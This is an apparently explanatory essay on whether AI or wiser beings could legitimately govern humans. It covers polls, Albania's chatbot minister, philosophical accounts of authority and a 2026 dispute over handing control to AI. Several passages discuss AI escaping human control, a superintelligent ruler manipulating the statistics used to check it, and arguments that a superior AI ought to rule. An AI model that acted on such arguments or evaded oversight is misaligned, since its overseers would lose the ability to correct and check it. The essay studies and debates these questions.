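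His survey supported this in part. Germans who were more committed to liberal democracy were less supportive of AI in high-level politics, but their commitment made no difference to their views on AI in routine administration. People with a technocratic view of democracy, who want experts to decide, did not welcome AI, although he had thought they might. Acceptance was higher only among people who thought any arrangement was fine as long as it gave people what they wanted.

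The result for technocrats is surprising because an AI looks like the ideal expert. Perhaps people who admire experts are thinking of humans who have spent years in a profession and can defend their advice to a committee.

The Jakarta Post suggests that IE's figure for China reflects output legitimacy, meaning that people there judge rulers more by outcomes than by elections. This is possible, but a single percentage can't show it. Chinese respondents might also have thought more highly of AI in general, or felt they had less to lose, since they don't choose their national legislators in competitive elections.

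### Efficiency and the feeling of control

In a 2020 experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 958 Germans to judge European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI alone or by both together. Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic. They rated joint decisions about as highly as those by politicians alone for both process and results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. König takes the study to show that people may reject AI even if it delivers better results.

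Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr looked at efficiency more closely in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). They presented people with cases of AI in taxation, welfare and law enforcement. Hearing about efficiency gains made participants trust the institution more but feel that citizens had less control. When the researchers drew attention to the risks of handing such tasks to AI, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

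Wuttke and colleagues warned that nobody might understand the AI's decisions, that people might be unable to challenge them, and that the government might become too dependent on the system to give it up. They think these risks could build up unnoticed while the system works well. For example, a tax office that replaces its inspectors with software will probably please taxpayers for years with faster refunds. If the software then starts making mistakes, the office may have nobody left who can do the inspectors' job.

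Better design might reduce the worry about challenging decisions. In a 2023 British experiment described by Pickering and colleagues, people supported AI-based public services more when the services were accurate and transparent and had an accessible way to appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved or when it was unclear how the service shared data. Appealing to a human gives people back some control, but only if they know that the software has wronged them.

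AI could also weaken faith in human governments without governing anything itself. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2026, Armin Granulo and colleagues analysed survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI was replacing jobs rather than creating them were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in political debate about technology. That link could have other causes, such as pessimism about the economy, so the researchers also ran experiments in the UK and the United States. Presenting AI as a replacement for workers lowered participants' trust in democracy.

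They did not test whether people who lose faith in elected governments become more willing to let software govern. Those who withdrew from politics might just as easily support nobody, or a human leader who promised to protect their jobs.

### AI on the ballot

A few candidates have asked voters to put software in office. In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in Tokyo, and promised that AI would guide policy. He came third, with about 4,000 votes. König describes the AI as the one running, but Matsuda was the legal candidate. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to vote in Parliament according to residents' views, which a chatbot would gather. He came last, with 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said that a chatbot called VIC would make all his decisions.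 He got 327 of about 11,000 votes.

This support is far below what IE or Rasmussen found, but candidates with no party and little money nearly always lose. Voters were also choosing a particular man and a particular program, while people answering a poll can imagine an AI that never makes mistakes.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania went further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, made a chatbot called Diella a minister. It had started that year as a text-based assistant that helped people use online government services. As minister, it was meant to handle public procurement, the government's purchases of goods and services from private suppliers. Rama said it would make Albania's public tenders "100% free of corruption", as Tech Policy Press' *Albania Is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms* recounts. Corruption has long held back the country's efforts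 to join the European Union.

Albania's appointment of Diella, a software system, appealed to the idea that software is impartial. In *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Andrew Sorota called Albania the first country to take a real step towards "algocracy", or government by algorithm. They said Diella would decide contracts worth over $1 billion a year, and objected that algorithms can't choose between competing values.

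Even a purchase can involve such a choice. If one company offers cheaper school meals and another would hire more local people, somebody has to decide how much each advantage is worth. Whoever writes the answer into Diella's instructions makes the political decision before any bids arrive.

It was also unclear whether Diella was a minister in more than name. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a human politician remained in charge. Rama treated the role partly as a joke. He said Diella was "pregnant with 83 children", meaning 83 digital assistants (Nikolic, *Democracy Meets AI*).

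Many Albanians were unimpressed. Opposition members of parliament protested noisily when the government played a video speech by Diella, and people joked on Facebook that in Albania even Diella would be corrupted, or would get the blame when the stealing went on. An Albanian writer criticized the government in Tech Policy Press for appointing Diella without any meaningful rules for AI. But the loudest reactions came from politicians and commentators, and they are a poor guide to what most Albanians thought. A shopkeeper who had lost contracts to a minister's friends, for example, might have welcomed any replacement for the minister.

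In December 2025, the head of the state agency that developed Diella was placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging public tenders.

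## Whether a wiser being would have the right to rule

Many objections to Albania's AI minister would disappear if the software were honest, impossible to rig and better at the job than any human. But it would still be unclear whether governing well gives anyone the right to govern. Plato thought that philosophers should rule because they know best. The same argument seems stronger for an alien or a machine, whose advantage over humans could be far greater than any human's advantage over another:

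1. The being knows better than we do how we ought to act.
2. So we would act better by following its directives than by relying on our own judgment.
3. We ought to act as well as we can.
4. So we ought to obey it.

Bernard Williams's benevolent aliens, who run peaceful societies much better than humans do, would seem to satisfy the first step. It is harder to show that humans would have a duty to obey them. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes this duty from two other reasons for doing what an authority says. People may already have a duty to do it, as they had a duty not to murder before any law forbade it, or they may be responding to a threat, as when someone hands her wallet to a highwayman. A duty to obey comes from the authority's command itself, and can bind people even in some cases where the authority is mistaken.

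### Raz's two conditions

Joseph Raz tried to explain how such a duty could arise. On his "service conception", an authority's job is to help the people it directs. His normal justification thesis is that one party normally has authority over a person if she would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting that party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

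The reasons have to be the subject's own. If the alien orders an evacuation because the dam is failing, it helps the townspeople act on reasons they already have, such as protecting their children. It doesn't help them do this if it orders the evacuation because it wants the reservoir for itself, however clever it is.

Suppose the town's dam keeper has to decide each day whether to open a gate. She chooses well 70 times in 100 on her own and 90 times in 100 when she follows the alien's directives. Obeying therefore gives her 20 more good decisions in every 100, which satisfies the thesis.

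If she treats the directives as advice and overrules every one she disagrees with, she is back to 70 good decisions. Suppose her mistakes and the alien's are unrelated. They will then disagree on 34 days in 100, and the alien will be right on 27 of those days and she on 7. If she overrules it on a random half of those days, she makes 80 good decisions. She can beat 90 only if she is right more often than not on the days when she overrules it.

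This helps explain why Raz thought that a directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, instead of being one more reason to weigh. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz compared a directive to a court's verdict, after which the parties can't argue the same case again. People must also be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing the reasons themselves, which they couldn't do with an order to release "as much water as is wise". *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) considers this condition in relation to AI that helps make laws.

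Authority of this kind depends on the person and the subject. A hydrologist who already chooses well 95 times in 100 would do worse by obeying the alien, so it would have no authority over her decisions about the gate. Its skill with gates also wouldn't give it authority over how the dam keeper raises her children.

Raz's second requirement, the independence condition, limits authority to matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Suppose 70% of people who choose their own spouses are happy with them, and 90% would be if the alien chose. Many would still rather choose for themselves, and Raz's account can explain why they would have no duty to marry the person the alien picked.

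But the condition is hard to apply. Placani argues that people may be unable to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. A yacht club member with no interest in inflatable water toys can easily leave the rules about them to the club's board. The townspeople, though, may think that arguing about the town's budget is part of governing themselves, in which case the alien could have authority over the gate but not the budget.

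Raz thought his two conditions might not always be enough. Some critics argue that political authority also requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create this bond. An alien that has just landed would have neither. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues more generally that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

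### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others, but in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) he denies that this gives those people the right to rule. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has consented, not because the doctor knows medicine. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

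In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepted that a boss can sometimes be legitimate. He only denies that knowing best is enough to make one legitimate. In his view, a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious points of view, for example, don't qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so the state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing them.

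In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. The test's result does depend heavily on which points of view count as qualified, and Estlund leaves the details open. If the test disqualified anyone who doubted a proven expert, it would do very little to block rule by experts.

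Estlund's objection is strongest when people can reasonably disagree about who the expert is. If the alien had correctly predicted every flood for 50 years, hardly anyone in the town could reasonably doubt that it knew more about floods than they did, so the objection would no longer rule out treating it as an expert on them.

But a ruler also has to make value judgments, such as how many homes to sacrifice to save a wetland. The alien's flood predictions are weak evidence of how well it would make these judgments, since an agent can be highly intelligent and have almost any goals. Someone could accept all its forecasts and still reasonably doubt its values. A wide gap in knowledge therefore weakens Estlund's reply much more on questions of fact than on questions of value.

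Consent can matter even when nobody doubts the expert. Adults may refuse an operation even though surgeons know far more about surgery than they do. But parents have authority over toddlers who never agreed to it, and Viehoff thinks this plausibly rests on the parents' better judgment. A defender of the alien could argue that humans are like toddlers compared to the alien. The comparison is imperfect because adults, unlike toddlers, can run their own lives, though perhaps less well than the alien could. They also might never outgrow its rule the way toddlers will outgrow their parents' authority.

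### Good results and fair procedures

The argument for rule by a wiser being relies on output legitimacy, the idea that good results justify a ruler's power. Rule by algorithm would rely on it too, according to The Jakarta Post. If only results matter, people governed by successful software can't object that nobody elected it.

Someone who cares about procedure could object to a wiser being's rule even if its every decision were correct. But fairness alone doesn't seem to be enough to justify a right to rule either. Nobody thinks we should make laws by tossing a coin, even though, as Estlund points out, a coin toss would give everyone an equal (zero) chance of changing the outcome and would be much cheaper than an election.

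Estlund's own view combines the two. A jury's verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because she privately thinks he is innocent. Estlund thinks democratic laws can be binding in the same way, because democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. Software might make more accurate decisions and still fail this requirement of acceptability if people could reasonably doubt its accuracy.

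Another objection is that a wiser ruler could leave its subjects unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a person is unfree if someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their life, even if that power is never used. Rost (2026) applies this definition to a superintelligent ruler in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate its subjects if they had no effective way to challenge it. The townspeople might live well under such an alien, but only for as long as it wanted them to.

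The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed that each citizen program an AI agent with their political preferences and that the agents negotiate laws. In Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), the philosopher Ted Lechterman replies that the experts who designed the algorithms would hold the real power. Voters would probably have to authorize those experts, so the country would still have representatives of a kind.

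### Lazar on authority and AI

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that to be justified, power has to serve good ends, follow proper procedures and belong to people with a right to use it. He calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards, and thinks they matter most when power governs people and the stakes are high.

His example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted phone apps to trace infected people's contacts. To work well on most phones, the apps had to use a system that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not add to the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

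*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that authority to govern must ultimately come from the governed community, through democratic procedures. The paper accepts that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post, often reaches reasonable decisions by careful procedures. But it argues that the board has no authority to govern, because Facebook created it alone.

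If Lazar is right, training an AI to share human values would satisfy only the "what" standard. He thinks it extremely unlikely that an AI could ever have proper authority of its own, so he wants researchers to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems rather than try to make them reliably serve human interests.

Voters could choose to give an AI authority, as some young Americans told pollsters they would like to do. Lazar questions whether a society that handed over important parts of its self-government to computer models would still be a society of equals. This objection seems stronger against a permanent transfer of power than against a limited one. Countries already let central banks set interest rates, but legislators can replace the people who run them. Giving an AI a narrow role that voters had to renew every few years would be easier to defend, provided they could really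 refuse.

Lazar also imagines a society called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives in a virtual world whose software makes forbidden acts impossible. They can't hit or rob one another, and the software blocks any message that breaks its designers' rules. A duty to obey would be pointless because nobody can disobey, but it still makes sense to ask what gave the designers the right to choose those rules. An account of the right to rule therefore has to cover more than when people should follow orders.

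### How subjects could check

The dam keeper also needs to know that the alien is as good as it claims. Raz agreed that nothing can be an authority unless its subjects can know that it meets his two conditions. Placani doubts that they can know this. She thinks the normal justification thesis shows only that people would do well to act as if someone had authority, which isn't a reason to believe that he has it. Raz's defenders could answer that having authority just means that people should treat your directives as binding.

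Viehoff raises a more practical difficulty. An expert can make up for people's poor judgment only if those people are better at identifying the expert than at making the decisions themselves. Suppose the dam keeper's orders come from either the alien or an impostor who is right only half the time, and she can't always tell which. She does better by obeying only if more than half the orders she follows come from the alien. If the impostor wants to flood the town and is right only 10 times in 100, more than three-quarters must come from the alien.

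A track record can help people judge someone's expertise when the results are easy to see. Viehoff points out that he can judge whether shoes fit without being able to make them. But people have to rely on their own moral views to judge someone's record on moral questions.

This can make a wise judge look worse than a flatterer. Suppose the dam keeper now judges moral disputes, each with two possible answers, and is right 70 times in 100, while the alien is right 90 times. If their mistakes are again unrelated and she marks the alien's answers against her own, the two will agree only 66 times in 100. She would agree 70 times with a being that never made a mistake and 100 times with one that repeated her opinions.

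People with different moral views would also recognize different experts. Viehoff thinks this prevents moral expertise from supporting political authority in a diverse society, because a ruler needs authority over most of the population, not just those who share its outlook.

People defer to machines they don't fully understand. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, and argues that a tool can be a legitimate epistemic authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and can't do. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts stricter views, which require an epistemic authority to have beliefs and be able to explain its judgments, with views that require only greater reliability. A calculator could qualify only under the second kind of view, and neither kind would give it a right to issue orders.

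Rost argues that checking becomes much harder as the gap in ability grows. He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of the first kind. Its developer kept its workings a trade secret, but people could have understood them. A superintelligent ruler's reasoning might be of the second kind, in which case publishing it would not help.

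The results of a superintelligent ruler could also be hard to judge. Legislators can check a central bank because they can see whether inflation is on target. A superintelligent ruler might change so many things that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to assess it. People would need to know whether those statistics measured what they cared about, and the ruler might be the only one able to tell them. Rost concludes that the argument from results leads to a regress, because checking the ruler requires abilities that only the ruler has.

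The regress is a serious problem for a ruler with broad powers, but less so for one with a narrow job. The townspeople don't have to understand the alien's hydrology to notice whether their houses have flooded. They would find it much harder to tell whether 30 years of its education policy had been good for their children.

### Whether perfection would be enough

Many believers think God is perfectly good and never makes a mistake, which makes him the extreme case of a wiser being. They don't need to check his judgment, although they still have to work out which commands are really his. On Raz's first condition, such a God would seem to have authority over nearly everything.

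The philosopher Mark Murphy disagreed in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002). He distinguished having a decisive reason to do whatever God commands from having that reason because God commands it. Suppose God is never wrong and tells a woman to visit her sick brother. She can be certain that she ought to go. But her brother's illness might be the whole reason, in which case God told her of a duty she already had. God would then be an infallible adviser, which is a kind of epistemic authority.

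Murphy examined arguments from God's perfection, theories about the nature of morality and general moral principles, and concluded that none shows that every rational creature is under God's authority. He thinks people have decisive reason to submit to God's rule, but they come under it only if they choose to let God's decisions replace their own.

If he is right, the four-step argument fails even for a perfect being, unless "obey" in the conclusion just means "do what the being recommends". An alien that was right 90 times in 100 would have a weaker claim. The townspeople could still have excellent reasons to do what it said, and even to accept its authority, but its wisdom alone would not give it authority over them.

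### Bostrom's cosmic host

In a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks whether humans should take account of powerful beings they have never met. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It could include advanced alien civilizations, superintelligent machines, a god, or whoever runs the computer simulation that humans may be living in. His reason is that a host could exist in several ways. For example, the universe may be so vast that it almost certainly contains other civilizations.

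Members of the host might share norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom argues that humans would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. The prudential reasons concern what might happen to humans. For example, if people live in a simulation, those running it could reward or punish them. Humans or their machines might also meet more powerful civilizations one day.

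Bostrom gives three possible grounds for the moral reasons. Cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, might be part of what morality is. Humans might also owe the host ordinary consideration, as a guest should follow house rules even if they seem odd. Or the host might know more about morality, since it knows more than humans about nearly everything else.

The prudential reasons can't give the host a right to rule, because people have the same kind of reason to obey Viehoff's highwayman. Those reasons support only the watchful caution that Feinberg called *respekt*. The moral reasons could support more than caution, but each depends on claims that are hard to establish.

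The comparison with a guest is imperfect, because guests choose to visit and can ask their hosts what the rules are. Bostrom's example of a train is closer: a passenger may have reason to leave a window open if the others in his compartment want it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. But nobody has heard from the cosmic host, whereas the other passengers have told him what they want.

The claim that the host knows more about morality is a version of the argument from expertise, and is even harder to check. Bostrom acknowledges that humans may have to use their own moral thinking to guess the host's moral views. He also considers that the host may consist mostly of AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals. If so, its members might agree because of similar engineering mistakes rather than moral insight.

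*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It argues that Bostrom needs better support for his assumptions about what superintelligent machines would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), by a religious transhumanist, argues that the host functions as God, and that people who expect humans to merge with superhuman AI are inconsistent if they remain atheists about the host. If the host is a kind of god, Murphy's argument applies to it too, and its greatness alone would not oblige humans to obey it.

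Bostrom recommends humility toward the host but doesn't say that humans must obey it. He says that humans should design any superintelligence they build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms. He also tentatively suggests that the host would dislike delays that made humans much less likely ever to build one. This is a lot to infer about beings that may not exist, and a company in a hurry to build superintelligence would have an obvious motive to believe it.

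## How these intuitions shape attitudes to advanced AI

In polls, most American voters oppose companies building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. Yet many people trust the chatbots they already use, and a large minority of Americans would give legal rights to an AI that could feel. Someone could hold all three views consistently, because they concern different machines. She might trust a chatbot because it helps with her tax return, fear a superintelligence because nobody could switch it off, and want legal rights for a sentient AI because it could suffer.

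### Support for sentient AI, and for banning it

The Sentience Institute, an American research organization, has tracked such views since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It surveyed nationally representative samples of US adults once in 2021 and twice in 2023, for a total of 3,500 people. In 2023, about one in five thought that some AI was already sentient. Most (71%) agreed that sentient AI would deserve respectful treatment, but only 38% supported legal rights for it. Majorities also supported banning AI smarter than humans (63%) and sentient AI (69%).

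If these samples represent the public, many of the same people wanted respect for sentient AI and a ban on creating it. The two figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% must have held both views, though the minimum is perhaps slightly lower because the percentages leave out people with no opinion. But the 38% who supported legal rights and the 63% who wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI could have been almost entirely different people, since those figures add up to only 101%.

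People could support a ban on sentient AI because they worry that it might suffer, rather than out of hostility towards it, just as people who care about dogs can oppose breeding ones that struggle to breathe. "Respect" is also vague, and respondents may only have meant that nobody should be cruel to a sentient AI.

In a third wave in late 2024, 17% of 1,099 adults believed sentient AI existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Belief in sentient AI had not spread since 2023, but support for banning its development had grown from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The 69% figure seems to come from the other 2023 survey, so it doesn't belong in this series. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it.

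Pauketat and colleagues also put the 2024 questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, the recruitment website that Global Dialogues uses. These participants were more familiar with AI than the representative sample, and 64% had talked to a robot or an AI, compared with 29%. They had less moral concern for AI and felt less threatened by it, and only 57% wanted to ban sentient AI. Demographic differences explained little of this. Many psychologists recruit participants through Prolific, so their studies may underestimate both public fear of AI and public moral concern for it.

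### Superintelligence, speed and survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make the widely reported 73%. But people can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without expecting it, just as a parent may worry that a child could get hit by a car and still let her walk to school. The 38% is probably a better guide to how many people are seriously afraid.

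When respondents to the same poll chose among four options for what AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate the systems' safety.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Around three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

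Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. These figures don't show that alarm grew during the year, because differences in wording and method could easily account for the gaps. Pew, for example, recorded 16% as "not sure", and some of those people would presumably have chosen "about right" if they had to pick a speed.

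Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked the most direct question about superintelligence in a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% can't be compared directly with the 63% who backed a ban in 2023, since a voter can oppose something without wanting to make it illegal.

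Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them, though the wording affected how negative the public looked. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

### Distrust of AI and distrust of its makers

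Someone might oppose superintelligence because she thinks nobody could control it, or because she doesn't want the present AI companies to control it. Better owners or stricter laws might relieve the second worry, but the first would remain however good the people running the companies were.

When Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Those who chose the first may also fear the second. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

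Distrust of AI companies is widespread and not new. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had at least some. In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 23% trusted AI companies, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and even more, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

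Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans support more regulation of AI, including majorities in both parties. Respondents most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to do the regulating, which helps explain how people can want rules while doubting the government's ability to write them.

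The Bryson Gillette question mixes distrust of the technology with distrust of its makers, because it was about companies building superintelligence. The 61% who expected little or no human control doubted the technology, since even an honest company could lose control of it. To separate the two, pollsters could ask some voters about a company and others about a public laboratory or an international project. If opposition were sharply lower for the laboratory, much of the opposition to the company would be about the makers.

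Participants in Global Dialogues trusted chatbots more than the companies behind them. Users can judge a chatbot from their own conversations with it, but they seldom see how the company makes decisions.

### Which intuitions explain which attitudes

Researchers have tested some of the links between the psychological processes and attitudes to advanced AI. Others are guesses based on how people judged robots or invented machines.

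| Attitude | Possible explanation | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a chatbot | It works well and seems moral | Measured as a correlation across 20 AI systems |
| Opposing superintelligence | Humans could not control it | Measured in an experiment with robots, inferred for superintelligence |
| Supporting rights for sentient AI | It could feel | Measured as a correlation for moral standing, inferred for legal rights |
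| Supporting regulation | Perceived risk, and trust in AI, its makers and the government | Measured as correlations in the AIMS survey |
| Distrusting AI companies | They have selfish motives | Measured in vignettes about invented executives, inferred for real companies |

The evidence about control comes from the video experiment in which people were more opposed to robotics research if they thought the robots could ignore commands. The Bryson Gillette results fit this explanation. In that poll, 58% of voters opposed superintelligence and 61% expected to lose control of it, but as few as 19% could have held both views.

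People tend to infer goodness from intelligence, but this may not be enough to make them welcome superintelligence. Participants who thought OmegaAI had become more moral often still thought it dangerous, and rated its morality below the midpoint. If voters judge superintelligence in the same way, the inference makes them less hostile to it but not supportive. This is a guess, because the polls didn't ask whether a superintelligence would be good.

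The survey data fit moral typecasting less well. If people find it hard to see a dangerous agent as a possible victim, sympathy for AI should fall as fear of it rises. But Americans' expectations of harm from AI and their moral concern for it both rose between 2021 and 2023. In 2024, people in the representative sample felt more threatened by AI than those in the Prolific sample, and also felt more moral concern for it.

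One explanation is that people who credit AI with more of a mind see it as both more dangerous and easier to wrong. Ratings of AI's mental capacities rose along with the other two and were also higher in the representative sample. But group averages can't show whether the same people changed in both ways. The arrival of ChatGPT might have frightened some Americans and made others sympathetic.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

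AI executives argued publicly about human control in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the argument that a wiser being ought to rule. They think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse it control. Supporters often give the example of self-driving cars, which people should presumably use if they crash less often than human drivers.

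Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources, perhaps by criteria derived from human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

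Executives at Anthropic's rivals had been defending human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that the opposite view was extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them thought it was good, so some are predicting a handover rather than recommending one.

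Amodei rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination any more than it would justify autocracy. He thought the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

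Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, writes that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the subject.

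Amodei's distinction is real, since a passenger who lets a car steer relies on its skill without giving it a right to command her. His remark about life-critical decisions is consistent with his denial if he meant tasks like driving. Distributing a country's resources would be governing, but he had raised that as a possibility, not a proposal. His rivals didn't specify which decisions people should keep, and their companies also sell software that works with less and less supervision. Castro suggests that the executives disagree less than their rhetoric implies. They also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic, for example, had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before.

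AI could still move gradually from doing tasks to governing without anyone deciding that it should. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If a government gave AI a thousand tasks, each for a good reason, voters could keep the right to overrule the results but no longer know when to do so.

Public opinion doesn't settle the dispute, because the eight in ten Americans who want the government to keep AI under human control agree with what both Amodei and Altman say. The pollsters didn't ask them whether a self-driving car or an automated tax office would count as losing control.

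### Whether AI rights will divide the public

Lucius Caviola, who led the studies of chimpanzees and Atlans, expects a different conflict, over whether AI systems are sentient and what they are owed. In *AI rights will divide us*, he argues that people will disagree deeply because there are strong motives for taking either side.

Many people will have reasons to resist giving AI systems freedom or the vote. They may favour organic beings over digital ones, as they favour humans over animals. Companies could earn trillions of dollars from AI workers, but would lose that income if the workers owned themselves. Others will fear that free AI systems could take power from humans. If each AI had a vote, copies could soon outnumber human voters.

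People who spend years with an AI companion may become convinced that it feels, and the companion might ask for protection. Caviola thinks some customers will want companions with real feelings and desires, possibly including a desire for freedom. He expects sympathy for AI to be selective. People might insist that companies treat companions well but themselves ignore software that works out of sight, much as they love their pets and overlook farm animals.

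Denying rights to sentient machines could be a terrible mistake, because billions of minds might suffer. It could also be terrible to grant rights too quickly, since people might waste resources on machines that feel nothing, or give power to machines that would use it against them. The revised paper, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, adds that more evidence may not bring agreement, because consciousness is hard to define and measure, and a system's humanlike behaviour may reveal little about how it works inside.

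The surveys support the claim that people disagree. In 2023, 38% of Americans favoured legal rights and more than half opposed them. Caviola cites a 2022 survey in which people were more willing to give robots basic rights, such as access to energy, than civil rights, such as voting and owning property. Compromise might therefore be easier to reach on protection from harm than on political power.

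Attitudes to AI don't divide neatly into support and opposition. In the 2024 AIMS data, people who read and watched more about AI felt more moral concern for it. Pauketat and colleagues' analysis implies that liberals were more supportive than conservatives of treating sentient AI well. Yet in the autumn poll on speed, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast. The American left may include many of the people most worried about AI and many of those most sympathetic to it.

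Disagreement doesn't always lead to conflict, and many people may not care enough about machines to fight over them. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), about 50 experts forecast what would happen if someone created a digital mind. Their median forecasts were that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support further civil rights. They gave a median probability of 37.5% that digital rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics, but individual answers varied greatly.

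*Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, a paper Google DeepMind published in June 2026, proposes ongoing public deliberation, through which people who disagree about consciousness might still agree on some rules. In the paper's example, people who grow attached to an AI and people who find the idea of its consciousness absurd might both accept a ban on designing chatbots to beg users not to leave, one group to prevent distress and the other to prevent manipulation.

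### From answers to behaviour

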